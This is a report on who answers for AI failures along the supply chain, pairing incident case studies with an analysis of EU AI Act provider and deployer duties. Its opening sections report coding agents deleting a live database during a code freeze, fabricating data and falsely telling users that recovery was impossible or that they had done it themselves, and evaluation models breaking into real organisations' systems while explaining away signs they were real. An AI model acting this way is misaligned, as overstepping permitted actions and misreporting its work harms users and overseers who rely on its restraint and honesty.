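In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business network for software founders, spent 12 days building software with Replit's coding agent, which uses a model connected to tools to write and run code. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted his live database and produced made-up data. It then told him that he could not restore the database from an earlier copy. Lemkin tried anyway, and wrote in a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work".

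Replit accepted responsibility within days. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) lists the repairs: automatic separation of development and live databases, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code.

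All of these are changes to Replit's product, but they don't prove that the cause lay there. A firm in Replit's position can change its own software quickly but usually can't retrain another company's model, so its repairs after an accident are better evidence of what it controls than of what went wrong.

Neither cause seems to have been enough alone. The database would have stayed intact if the model had obeyed the freeze or had lacked access to live data. Yu and colleagues' simulated bank had the same structure, with a rule that existed only in words and a tool the model could use to break it.

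Similar failures with other products suggest that the model's part in the failure was not unique to one model. Only days later, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was trying it out, as Jack Vanlightly recounts on his blog. In May 2026 a developer reported that a Gemini 3.5 coding agent, running with a third party's autonomy rules, had gone far beyond the requested fix and taken a website down for 33 minutes. According to the AI Incident Database, the developer restored the site by hand, and the agent then allegedly claimed to have done so itself and fabricated records of the recovery. Google had not independently verified the incident.

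These are anecdotes, and nobody knows how many similar sessions ended well. But if the weakness is common, a developer can't easily argue that its model works properly everywhere else, and an integrator can't claim to have been surprised, at least after July 2025. Protecting live data from a coding agent also takes little effort.

### A simulation connected to the internet

The fullest evidence comes from tests rather than a customer's product. Anthropic pays outside firms, including Irregular, to help measure how well its models can break into computer systems. In some tests, the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the environment Irregular had built was connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) attributes this mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two firms.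 In three incidents, models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were running without the misuse safeguards included in the released versions, as is usual in such tests.

Anthropic first judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment ...". The harness is the software and environment around the model. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its later assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers a fourth incident and finds two faults in the models themselves. The models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and they were too willing to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic also regretted relying in July on the models' written reasoning as a guide to what they believed.

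There is good evidence that the environment mattered. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all reached outside organisations during tests with the same firm, Irregular. Anthropic also believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. However, EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) points out that Irregular had no part in two other incidents from the same period, including the one in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

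However, the models did not all behave alike. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. An internal research model stopped when it realised the same thing, but it continued in most reruns from earlier points. Anthropic then ran several models in a simulated copy of one of the incidents. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models in roughly 30%. The difference must come from the models, since the set-up was the same. The 30% rate suggests that the set-up was dangerous even with the better models. Anthropic treats these figures with caution because the newer models acted only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true this time.

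Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that is further evidence that the cause lay partly in Mythos 5. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model internet access in a test, and it again took unauthorised actions. The model can therefore misbehave without a false statement about the internet. The misbehaviour did require internet access and a task that involved attacking something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. On this evidence, neither the model nor the environment was enough to cause the behaviour alone.

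Anthropic was judging its own product in both verdicts. The second deserves more trust, partly because it is worse for the company. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

In July, Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", while noting that either firm could have checked the connections or read the logs. It has since tightened its monitoring, added tests for the two faults and set requirements for outside testers. Irregular stressed that no model had broken out of a sealed environment. Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

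Anthropic had complete transcripts and could rerun its models from any point in them. Even so, its first search, which covered 141,006 runs, missed an incident, and it revised its first conclusion in September. Outsiders judging Tessa or New York's chatbot have had little more than screenshots and interviews, so their conclusions should carry less weight.

### How far the records can be trusted

These five cases are not a fair sample of deployment-specific failures. They are included because someone involved described them in detail, which is easier when a failure has a visible turning point, such as an upgrade or a changed prompt. A weakness in the model that gives each of a thousand deployers one bad answer a month has no such turning point, so these cases probably make causes in the deployment look more common than they are.

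For each incident, the AI Incident Database lists the alleged developers separately from the alleged deployers. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025. The developer and deployer were both known in 71.5% of incidents. They were the same in almost 45% of all incidents, which leaves roughly 27% in which they were known and different. In 9.4% neither was known, and most of those involved deepfakes.

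The 27% is only a loose guide to how often one company's model fails in another's product. Many of these incidents don't involve general-purpose models. They include seven in which police used ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and false arrests in Detroit after police used facial recognition. The database also counts anyone who produced "either the parts or the whole" of a system as a developer, so it can list a firm like Cass or Replit as a product's developer without mentioning the company that trained the underlying model.

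Even the basic figures differ between analyses. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which draws on the same database, reports that the developer is unknown in almost half of incidents. The figures from Richards and colleagues imply a share of at most 28.5%. Newer incidents and different sorting methods may explain some of the difference. The tracker's team warns in MIT's *How is AI harming us?* that it has not yet systematically validated its classifications.

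The model version and system prompt involved in an incident are probably seldom known, though nobody seems to have counted how often they are. Ezell and colleagues write that incident databases do not systematically record the information needed to identify causes, because reporting is voluntary and the useful material is often sensitive. They want developers and deployers to keep logs of what an agent did, documentation of the system and details of its tools, and to give them to investigators on request. The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation, where official investigators can obtain this kind of evidence, but its own volunteers and editors mostly collect news stories in English.

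News outlets favour surprising stories. If a shop's chatbot left out a warning about a plug, it would probably make the news only if someone was seriously injured and a reporter learned that a chatbot was involved. Incident summaries can also be wrong. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident monitor for which AI writes some of the text. Its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. The entry's short summary names Replit and Lemkin but no underlying model. For two of the Claude incidents, the AI Incident Database lists the deployer as "AI agent system deployers", which is too broad to identify anyone.

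Companies volunteer little information about incidents. Richards and colleagues looked at the 163 reports that the database's editors had tagged as responses to incidents, and only five were official statements volunteered by a developer or deployer. More often, a company answered a journalist by placing responsibility on someone else. When a system for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could tailor it to their own practice. Richards and colleagues found no response from large technology companies to incidents in which other businesses had deployed their language models. The developer's account would be most useful in those incidents. The sample is small, and the data end in early 2025.

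*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a draft reporting form that would help locate the cause. The form has fields for the model's name and version, its intended and actual uses, and the "deployment configuration", including the system's autonomy and its connections to other tools. The reporter can also attribute the incident to the data, the model, the system or the context of deployment. But the form covers only the systems "known to the reporter", so Maxwell could have described her conversation with Tessa in full but would have had to leave the model's name blank.

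## When does the EU AI Act make a deployer answer as the provider?

The firm that ran Tessa and the charity that offered it disputed whether the charity had agreed to a generative feature. Tessa was an American product, but in the EU, the AI Act is meant to prevent such disputes by giving each company in the chain a legal role with set duties. The heaviest duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. A deployer can become the provider by changing the system or its purpose, possibly without realizing it.

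Most of these duties concern only high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two kinds. The first is a system that is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of such a product, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. The second is a system with a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

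### What each role requires

A provider must show through a conformity assessment that its system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself. The table compares the main duties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems and other parties* with those in *Article 26*, a page on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site for the Act.

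| | Provider (Article 16) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Meet the Act's requirements, assess conformity, add the CE mark and register the system | Assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell workers if an employer will use it on them |
| During use | Run a quality management system and keep the documentation | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, and make sure any input data under its control is relevant and representative |
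| Logs | Keep those it controls | Keep those it controls for at least six months |
| When something goes wrong | Correct the system and inform the others concerned | Suspend use if following the instructions may create a risk, and report serious incidents |

A deployer has to monitor the system, but the provider has to show that it is fit for its purpose. The conformity assessment covers the whole system, not just the model, so it could catch a failure that appears only with a particular prompt or set of documents. If a deployer changes the system after the assessment, someone needs to assess it again, and who that is depends on the rules on changing roles.

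National authorities enforce both sets of duties. They can order a company to correct or withdraw a system, and can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act gives the injured person no claim for damages, so an applicant wrongly rejected by a faulty hiring tool can complain to the authority but must seek compensation under other laws.

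### Three ways to become the provider

Article 25(1) treats a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party as the provider of a high-risk system in three situations. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the wording as amended in July 2026:

- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
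- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The rule about names is the easiest to apply. If a supermarket chain buys a finished CV-screening system and offers it to its franchisees under the chain's own brand, the chain becomes the provider even though it hasn't changed the software. The companies may agree by contract to divide the duties differently.

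In all three situations, the original provider stops being the provider of that system, though it remains the provider of the copies its other customers use. It normally has to help its successor, but a retailer that becomes the provider still has to answer to the authorities for a system whose model it did not train and probably can't inspect.

### When a change is substantial

A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan for it in the original conformity assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then counts as new and needs its own assessment, although the company does not have to repeat tests on parts the change does not affect.

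*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, applies this definition to a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to judge existing employees for promotion. The department feeds in attendance records and performance reviews, which the vendor had not used to train or validate the model, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Unless the original assessment anticipated these changes, they are likely to be substantial, which would make the retailer the provider.

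In one harder version of the case, Schnurr has the retailer use the unmodified software for every job it advertises. Schnurr regards an expansion within one listed use as ambiguous. But there is a good argument that the purpose has changed, because the vendor's assessment of the system for shop assistants shows little about how it ranks accountants.

In another version, the HR department retrains the model each year on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but the system's relative accuracy across demographic groups may change. The Act exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them. The same retraining could therefore count as a substantial modification for one vendor's customer but not for another's.

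The HR department might also use the vendor's controls to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The vendor clearly expected customers to use them, but may not have assessed every combination of settings. In Schnurr's last version, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which significantly alters the system's accuracy. Even if that is a substantial modification, the retailer did not make it, so the vendor should remain the provider and carry out the new assessment.

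Schnurr points out that vendors can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. Assessing a wider range of settings and job types takes more work at the start but gives customers more room to make changes without becoming providers. Two retailers could therefore make identical changes to similar products and end up with different legal roles because their vendors' original assessments differed in scope.

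A new system prompt can also be a substantial modification. Among the changes that may alter a system's risks, Schnurr lists fine-tuning, new tools, weaker filters, different arrangements for human oversight, and revised prompts that "unlock new capabilities". The legal definition does not require a new capability, so a prompt that only limits the length of answers could qualify. If a two-sentence limit made a hiring tool omit the reasons for its rankings, the people overseeing it could no longer check them, and the change might well affect compliance.

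Schnurr wants the rule to exclude routine updates as far as possible, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. The think tank's project received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and a narrow rule would suit such companies. But Schnurr also raises the possibility of periodic checks on whether many small updates add up to a substantial one, which would make the rule harder to evade.

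### A hiring tool built on a general model

The rule on changed purpose matters most for general-purpose models, because companies often buy a general system and then put it to a specific use. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and receives a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the system a purpose listed in Annex III, even though it has not altered the model.

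This result seems right because the company chose the task, wrote the prompt and can test the finished tool on realistic CVs. It would probably be the provider even without Article 25, since the Act's ordinary definition of a provider includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name.

In a less certain example, a company licenses the same system as an assistant for all its employees. HR staff still rank the applicants themselves, but use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some ask it to systematically compare applicants' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this use is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the company a provider.

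The Commission's draft guidelines partly clarify which AI systems are high-risk. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the test is whether a system "materially influences" a decision about a person. Tools that score, filter or rank applicants, or produce individual evaluations that staff rely on, will typically be high-risk. Tools that only put CV data into a standard structure, find duplicates or schedule interviews can fall outside the category.

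Under that test, copying each applicant's degrees into a table would probably be safe, but comparing whose experience is better probably would not. A summary might or might not be. A recruiter with 300 applications may never open the original CVs, so leaving a qualification out of the summary can determine who gets an interview.

The company could try to rely on Article 6(3), which exempts some systems within the Annex III areas, such as those that do only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. The exemption does not cover systems that materially influence the decision, and it never covers systems that profile people. Having a person make the final choice is not enough either, because human involvement does not change a system's high-risk status under the draft guidelines, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

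Schnurr describes a similar difficulty at a university. Lecturers use a general assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then mark students' papers by hand against those answers. The assistant is never given a student's work, yet an error in a model answer could affect every mark. If the threshold for a changed purpose is low, the habits of individual staff could turn universities and employers into providers without any decision by management. Schnurr thinks this could conflict with the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. But a high threshold would let a company get most of the effect of a ranking tool by leaving its recruiters to improvise one.

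### When a general assistant is already high-risk

The rule on changed purpose applies only to a system that was not already high-risk, and the Commission's draft may make this condition harder to meet. Under the draft, high-risk uses count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently exclude those uses. The system is then high-risk from the start. An exclusion buried in the terms of service does not change this if the marketing promotes such uses.

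This could keep the provider's duties with the vendor. If a vendor advertises its assistant for recruitment, a customer that uses it to compare applicants hasn't changed its purpose, so the customer would have only a deployer's duties. DLA Piper thinks the draft largely confirms that whoever directs a high-risk use bears the burden, but that this paragraph complicates matters for companies selling general systems. The Act itself supports placing more of the burden on vendors that market broadly, because it defines intended purpose as the use the *provider* intends, as shown in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

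However, the paragraph applies to systems, and a model alone is not a system. A developer that only supplies a model for others to build on could therefore argue that it has not put any high-risk system on the market.

### A hospital where nobody changed the failing part

In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors, and each system passed its own conformity assessment. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest how much anaesthetic to give, and System C uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm if the patient's condition worsens on the ward. System D allocates beds based partly on System C's output.

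System A's vendor then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients. The new version is more accurate for elderly people. The change follows a plan the vendor declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But a "high risk" score now means something slightly different. Systems B and C may receive scores outside the range their vendors validated them for, and System C's alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed System C.

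Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines treat several systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. This prevents companies from avoiding the high-risk category by splitting a tool into harmless-looking parts. The rule helps the hospital less, because its four systems are already high-risk and the open question is who must check the combination. If the four form one system, the hospital looks like the most natural provider because it connected them. It is also the party most likely to see all four outputs, though it knows the least about the models that produce them.

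The vendors would still have some responsibility. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. System A's vendor should therefore ask which other systems use its scores. This monitoring may reveal the problem only after System C has missed a patient, but testing the whole chain before the update could have found it earlier.

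### Agents that take on a high-risk task

Schnurr's hardest case is an agent that moves into a high-risk area without anyone deciding that it should. A vendor gives a general assistant the ability to plan and use outside tools, and a customer connects the assistant to its internal systems. If a manager then asks the assistant to clear a backlog of email, it might find job applications, decide which are weak and send rejections. A tool built to do this would be high-risk, but here nobody built or configured one.

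Under Article 25, responsibility depends on who modified the system's purpose, a question that may have no good answer here. The manager asked for a tidy inbox, and the vendor supplied the ability to act but did not know about the applications. Schnurr concludes that the rule is not well suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks the Commission for guidance on dividing responsibility between the vendor and the organisation using the agent.

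The draft guidelines partly answer this question. Arthur Cox notes that they call for assessing an agent's linked actions together when they serve a high-risk purpose. The paragraph on broad marketing also applies in particular to feasible and reasonably foreseeable uses. A vendor that sells an agent for any kind of office work can reasonably foresee that it will handle job applications, so there is a strong case for treating the vendor as the provider of a high-risk system from the start. The case is weaker if the vendor clearly excluded recruitment throughout its materials and the customer gave the agent access to the HR inbox anyway.

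### Becoming the provider of the model

Under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, a provider must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce risks. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats fine-tuners as a separate group in the chain, but the Act gives them no separate role. Their status depends on whether they count as the provider of the modified model.

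The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. Even then, the company need only document its own changes and new training data. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) adds that the fraction is an "indicative criterion" for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so other changes could in theory qualify.

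Ordinary fine-tuning is nowhere near this threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An integrator fine-tunes it on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times. Each token takes roughly the same compute in both kinds of training, so the two amounts of text can stand in for compute:

Integrator: 10,000 × 1,000 × 3 = 30 million tokens

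Threshold: 15 trillion ÷ 3 = 5 trillion tokens

The integrator would need to do about 170,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. A system prompt involves no training, so it cannot reach the threshold.

Yet changes this small can strongly affect safety. Fraser and colleagues found this with fine-tuning, and Rodríguez Salgado found it with a single added sentence. Under the Commission's threshold, neither change would count as producing a new model.

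A high threshold makes sense because many companies fine-tune models. Making each of them a model provider would produce a lot of paperwork, most of which would describe the model rather than show that a particular product is safe. But Orrick points out that the Act and the guidelines don't specify who must keep the documentation accurate after a change below the threshold. This seems to leave the job to the original developer, unless the modifier releases the model under its own name. The Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the developer about the change, so the developer may have to document a change it doesn't know about.

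The Act has separate thresholds for becoming the provider of a model and the provider of a system. A company that lightly fine-tunes a model to rank CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system, but not of the model inside it. Therefore, only the rules for systems are likely to make an integrator responsible for the effects of a prompt or a small training set, and mainly in high-risk uses.

### The rules that do not apply yet

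Becoming the provider of a high-risk system has few immediate consequences in December 2026. The duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law, took effect on 27 July. The Omnibus postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

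The delay happened partly because there were no technical standards to show companies how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

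The guidance that would settle Schnurr's doubtful cases is also late. The Commission said in its May draft that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, but it does not appear to have published a draft of them since. The guidelines on high-risk classification are not final either. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expects the Commission to adopt them by the end of 2026. Neither set will bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

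### Why the wood chipper falls outside

The garden retailer's assistant is probably not high-risk. Annex III does not list advice on garden machinery as a use. The product route probably doesn't apply either, because the assistant is a service on a shop's website and not a component of the wood chipper. The question would be much closer for a manufacturer that built an assistant into the chipper's controls, since a chipper is a dangerous machine and the Act's original definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers people. The Omnibus has since amended that definition.

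If the assistant is not high-risk, none of the three situations in Article 25 can arise. The rules on branding and substantial modification cover only high-risk systems, so they don't apply to the retailer's branding of the assistant or to the two-sentence limit, even if that limit removed a vital warning. The third situation requires someone to give the system a high-risk purpose, and nobody did. Adding the limit also used no training compute, so it could not make anyone the provider of a new model.

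The assistant still has a provider in the ordinary sense. This may be the software firm that built it, or the retailer if it had the assistant built to order and put it into service under its own name. Which of them it is makes little difference to the customer's safety. The provider's main remaining duty, described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, is to inform people that they are dealing with an AI system, and that notice would not have told the customer to unplug the machine.

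The Act would probably not require the retailer or the software firm to report the accident either. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the general duty to report serious incidents concerns high-risk systems. The model's developer might have to report the injury if the model counted as having systemic risk, but the developer would first have to learn of the injury.

Other EU laws on consumer protection and product safety still apply, but the AI Act itself gives the retailer little reason to investigate a pattern of bad answers. If the assistant were high-risk and the new rules were in force, managers who read complaints about missing safety warnings would have to suspend it and inform the provider and the authority. The assistant is probably not high-risk, so they could leave it running without breaching the Act.

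## What must developers and deployers tell each other about a model's weaknesses?

Suppose the developer of the garden retailer's model has noticed that the model tends to drop warnings when its answers have to be very short. The developer doesn't know that a garden shop uses the model, or that the shop's assistant has a two-sentence limit. The software firm that built the assistant knows both facts but doesn't know about the tendency. Either company could have prevented the accident if the other had shared what it knew. Because neither did, each can truthfully say that it did not foresee the injury.

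Teichmann argues that the law should place duties on whoever can reasonably foresee and prevent a harm. But if those duties depend only on what each company could foresee, ignorance becomes a good defence, so companies also need a duty to tell one another what they know. The AI Act contains several such duties, though most of them concern high-risk systems and do not apply yet.

### What an integrator can already demand

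Although the wood chipper assistant is probably not high-risk, the developer of its general-purpose model must still provide documentation to any company that intends to build the model into an AI system. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the documentation must give that company "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The software firm is entitled to this documentation, but the retailer is entitled to it only if the retailer counts as the assistant's provider.

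The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents. These would give the software firm the model's release date, licence and number of parameters, the developer's usage policy, the kinds of system the model suits, and where the training data came from. The firm would also learn the maximum size of the model's outputs, but not what the model leaves out when the outputs are short. The list doesn't include failure modes or test results. The developer must record its test results in a separate document, but has to give that document only to the authorities, and only when they ask.

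The list is a minimum, however, and developers must also give integrators a good understanding of the model. A developer that knows about the missing warnings and supplies only the listed items has therefore arguably broken Article 53. The wording supports this reading, but nobody has settled how much an integrator must know to have a "good" understanding. Teichmann writes that Article 53 also requires developers to document "foreseeable unintended outcomes", but Article 53 does not contain that phrase.

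Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice. Its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) covers both kinds of documentation, and under it developers should keep the information useful as markets and technology change.

An integrator that receives too little information from a developer can now complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites reasoned complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, with evidence where possible. Complaints can't be anonymous, so a small firm may hesitate to accuse the company whose model its product depends on. It may also struggle to show that the developer left something out, at least until the omission causes a failure.

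Some models fall outside the duty. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reports that developers have until 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Article 53 also exempts models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, unless they have systemic risk. A firm that builds on a small open model may therefore have no right to any of this documentation, even though some of the small models in the language experiments had the largest safety gaps.

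### What the high-risk rules will add

The Act's rules for high-risk systems are more specific about weaknesses. They cover two situations, and the 2026 amendments changed both.

In the first case, a company takes an existing AI system and becomes its provider, for instance by turning a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants. Article 25(2) requires the original provider to help. Under the amended text on the AI Act Service Desk, that help must include, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted access for testing and validation. The new provider may need this access to find weaknesses that the original provider never looked for. For example, it could ask to run the same CVs through an earlier version of the system to find out whether an update had changed the rankings.

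Because the duty covers only "known" failures, an original provider that has never tested its assistant on CVs has no failures with CVs to disclose. The rule could discourage testing, because a written list of failure modes is also evidence of what the provider knew. A provider may instead be tempted to list every conceivable fault, so that it can later point to a warning that nobody could have found among the others.

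In the second situation, a company builds a high-risk system from parts supplied by others. Article 25(4) requires the company and each supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give. Lawmakers deliberately added suppliers of an "AI model" to the text, alongside those of tools, services and components. In March, Bertuzzi's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (2026) reported that officials in the European Parliament had agreed to extend the cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models and to attach penalties. The final law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes breaches of both paragraphs punishable by fines.

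Article 25(4) does not mention failure modes. A firm that builds a hiring tool on a licensed model must therefore get the supplier to agree that they are "necessary" information, and the supplier may be a far larger company. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary template contract terms. These would help small firms most if they copied the wording on failure modes from Article 25(2).

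### When the original provider has ruled out high-risk use

Article 25(2) exempts the original provider from having to give the new provider documentation or cooperation if the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

There is a fair argument for letting vendors withhold what they know about a model's weaknesses in uses they have ruled out. A company that sells a writing assistant has not chosen to sell hiring tools, and it would be odd if a customer could force it to support one by ignoring its instructions. But if an employer ranks applicants with the assistant anyway, the vendor may know exactly how it goes wrong on CVs and can lawfully keep that to itself, which leaves the applicants worse off than if the vendor had allowed the use.

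The exception might also let vendors avoid the duty with a single sentence. The Act doesn't define "clearly" or specify whether a line in the terms of service is enough when the advertising suggests the opposite. The sensible reading is that it isn't, which fits the Commission's draft view that such a line does not settle a system's intended purpose. Even a valid exclusion affects only the duty in Article 25(2). If the vendor also developed the underlying model, it must still give companies that build on that model the documentation Article 53 requires.

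Article 25(4) has no exception like the one in Article 25(2), but Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes one. Suppliers could exempt themselves by ruling out high-risk use in their terms, unless they had knowingly accepted such use, for instance by marketing their product for it. That condition would also improve the exception in Article 25(2).

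### Companies that have no contract with each other

Two companies can make a written agreement only if they know of each other. In one of Schnurr's examples, a firm builds a high-risk system on Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on a model from OpenAI. The firm has a contract with Microsoft but perhaps none with OpenAI. Cloud companies that host other developers' models create the same gap between the firm and the model's developer. An agent widens the gap because it may choose a web service while it is running, and the service's owner may never learn that the service is part of a hiring tool.

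Schnurr therefore wants each company to get information from its direct supplier, so the firm would ask Microsoft, and Microsoft would ask OpenAI. This follows existing contracts and spares the firm from tracking down every supplier. But Article 25(4) largely leaves out relationships further up the supply chain, so the answer would depend on what Microsoft had negotiated with OpenAI. A warning can also lose detail each time someone passes it on.

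Schnurr's recommendation to limit duties under Article 25(4) to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system is more questionable. The limit is reasonable for a search engine that an agent happens to call, but it would mean that a model's developer owed the hiring firm nothing under Article 25(4) if the firm got the model through another company. Schnurr also suggests that the more an input shapes the system's risks, the more information a provider should be able to request about it. By that measure, a provider should usually be able to request more from the model's developer than from most other suppliers. Microsoft, a member of the think tank, has an interest in which suppliers have these duties.

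### Reports from deployers and providers

The deployer of a high-risk system sees its failures in use, and must report serious incidents and risks to the provider and the authorities. The provider must then also report under the European Commission's *Article 73*. It must report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, became aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

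The provider must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could obscure the cause. If the wood chipper assistant were high-risk, the software firm would have to tell them before deleting the two-sentence limit to see whether the warnings came back. That rule would preserve the kind of evidence that was missing in the cases of Tessa and New York's chatbot.

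It is less clear which incidents count as serious. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the threshold as vague and questions whether it will be interpreted uniformly. The European Commission was due to issue guidance by August 2025 but did not open a consultation on a draft until September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

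The larger gap is that the report may never reach the model's developer. Schnurr points out that Article 73 requires the provider to cooperate with the authorities but doesn't require the companies in the chain to cooperate with each other. A supplier has to help with an investigation only as far as Article 25(4) requires. That paragraph covers what suppliers give to providers, so it doesn't require the provider to tell the developer that the model has failed. But the provider may need the developer's help, because a firm that uses a model over the internet typically can't see the developer's logs.

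Article 55, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires developers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and possible remedies and to report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It doesn't mention telling other customers. A developer could therefore report one customer's accident and propose a fix to the AI Office without warning everyone else who uses the model in the same way, unless another duty or a contract required it.

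The Commission may end up best placed to spot failures that recur across deployments. National authorities must immediately notify it of every serious incident they learn about, and Article 55 reports go to its AI Office. It could notice that a hiring tool in Spain and an exam grader in Poland, both built on the same model, had failed in the same way, provided that both reports named the model.

The wood chipper accident may still have to be reported. Schnurr notes that the EU's general regulation on market surveillance applies to all AI systems under the Act, high-risk or not. Under that regulation, providers must inform the authorities if they have reason to believe that their system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The software firm would have such a reason if the retailer passed on the injured customer's complaint.

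### What applies in December 2026

| Who must tell whom | What | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer to integrator | Capabilities and limitations (Article 53) | Applies, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk to the AI Office | Serious incidents and possible remedies (Article 55) | Applies, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Original provider to the company that replaces it | Documentation, known failure modes, access for testing (Article 25(2)) | Waits until December 2027 or August 2028 |
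| Supplier of a model or other part to the provider of a high-risk system | Whatever their written agreement specifies (Article 25(4)) | Waits until the same dates |
| Deployer to provider and authorities | Risks and serious incidents (Article 26) | Waits until the same dates |
| Provider of a high-risk system to the authorities | Serious incidents (Article 73) | No practical effect before the same dates |

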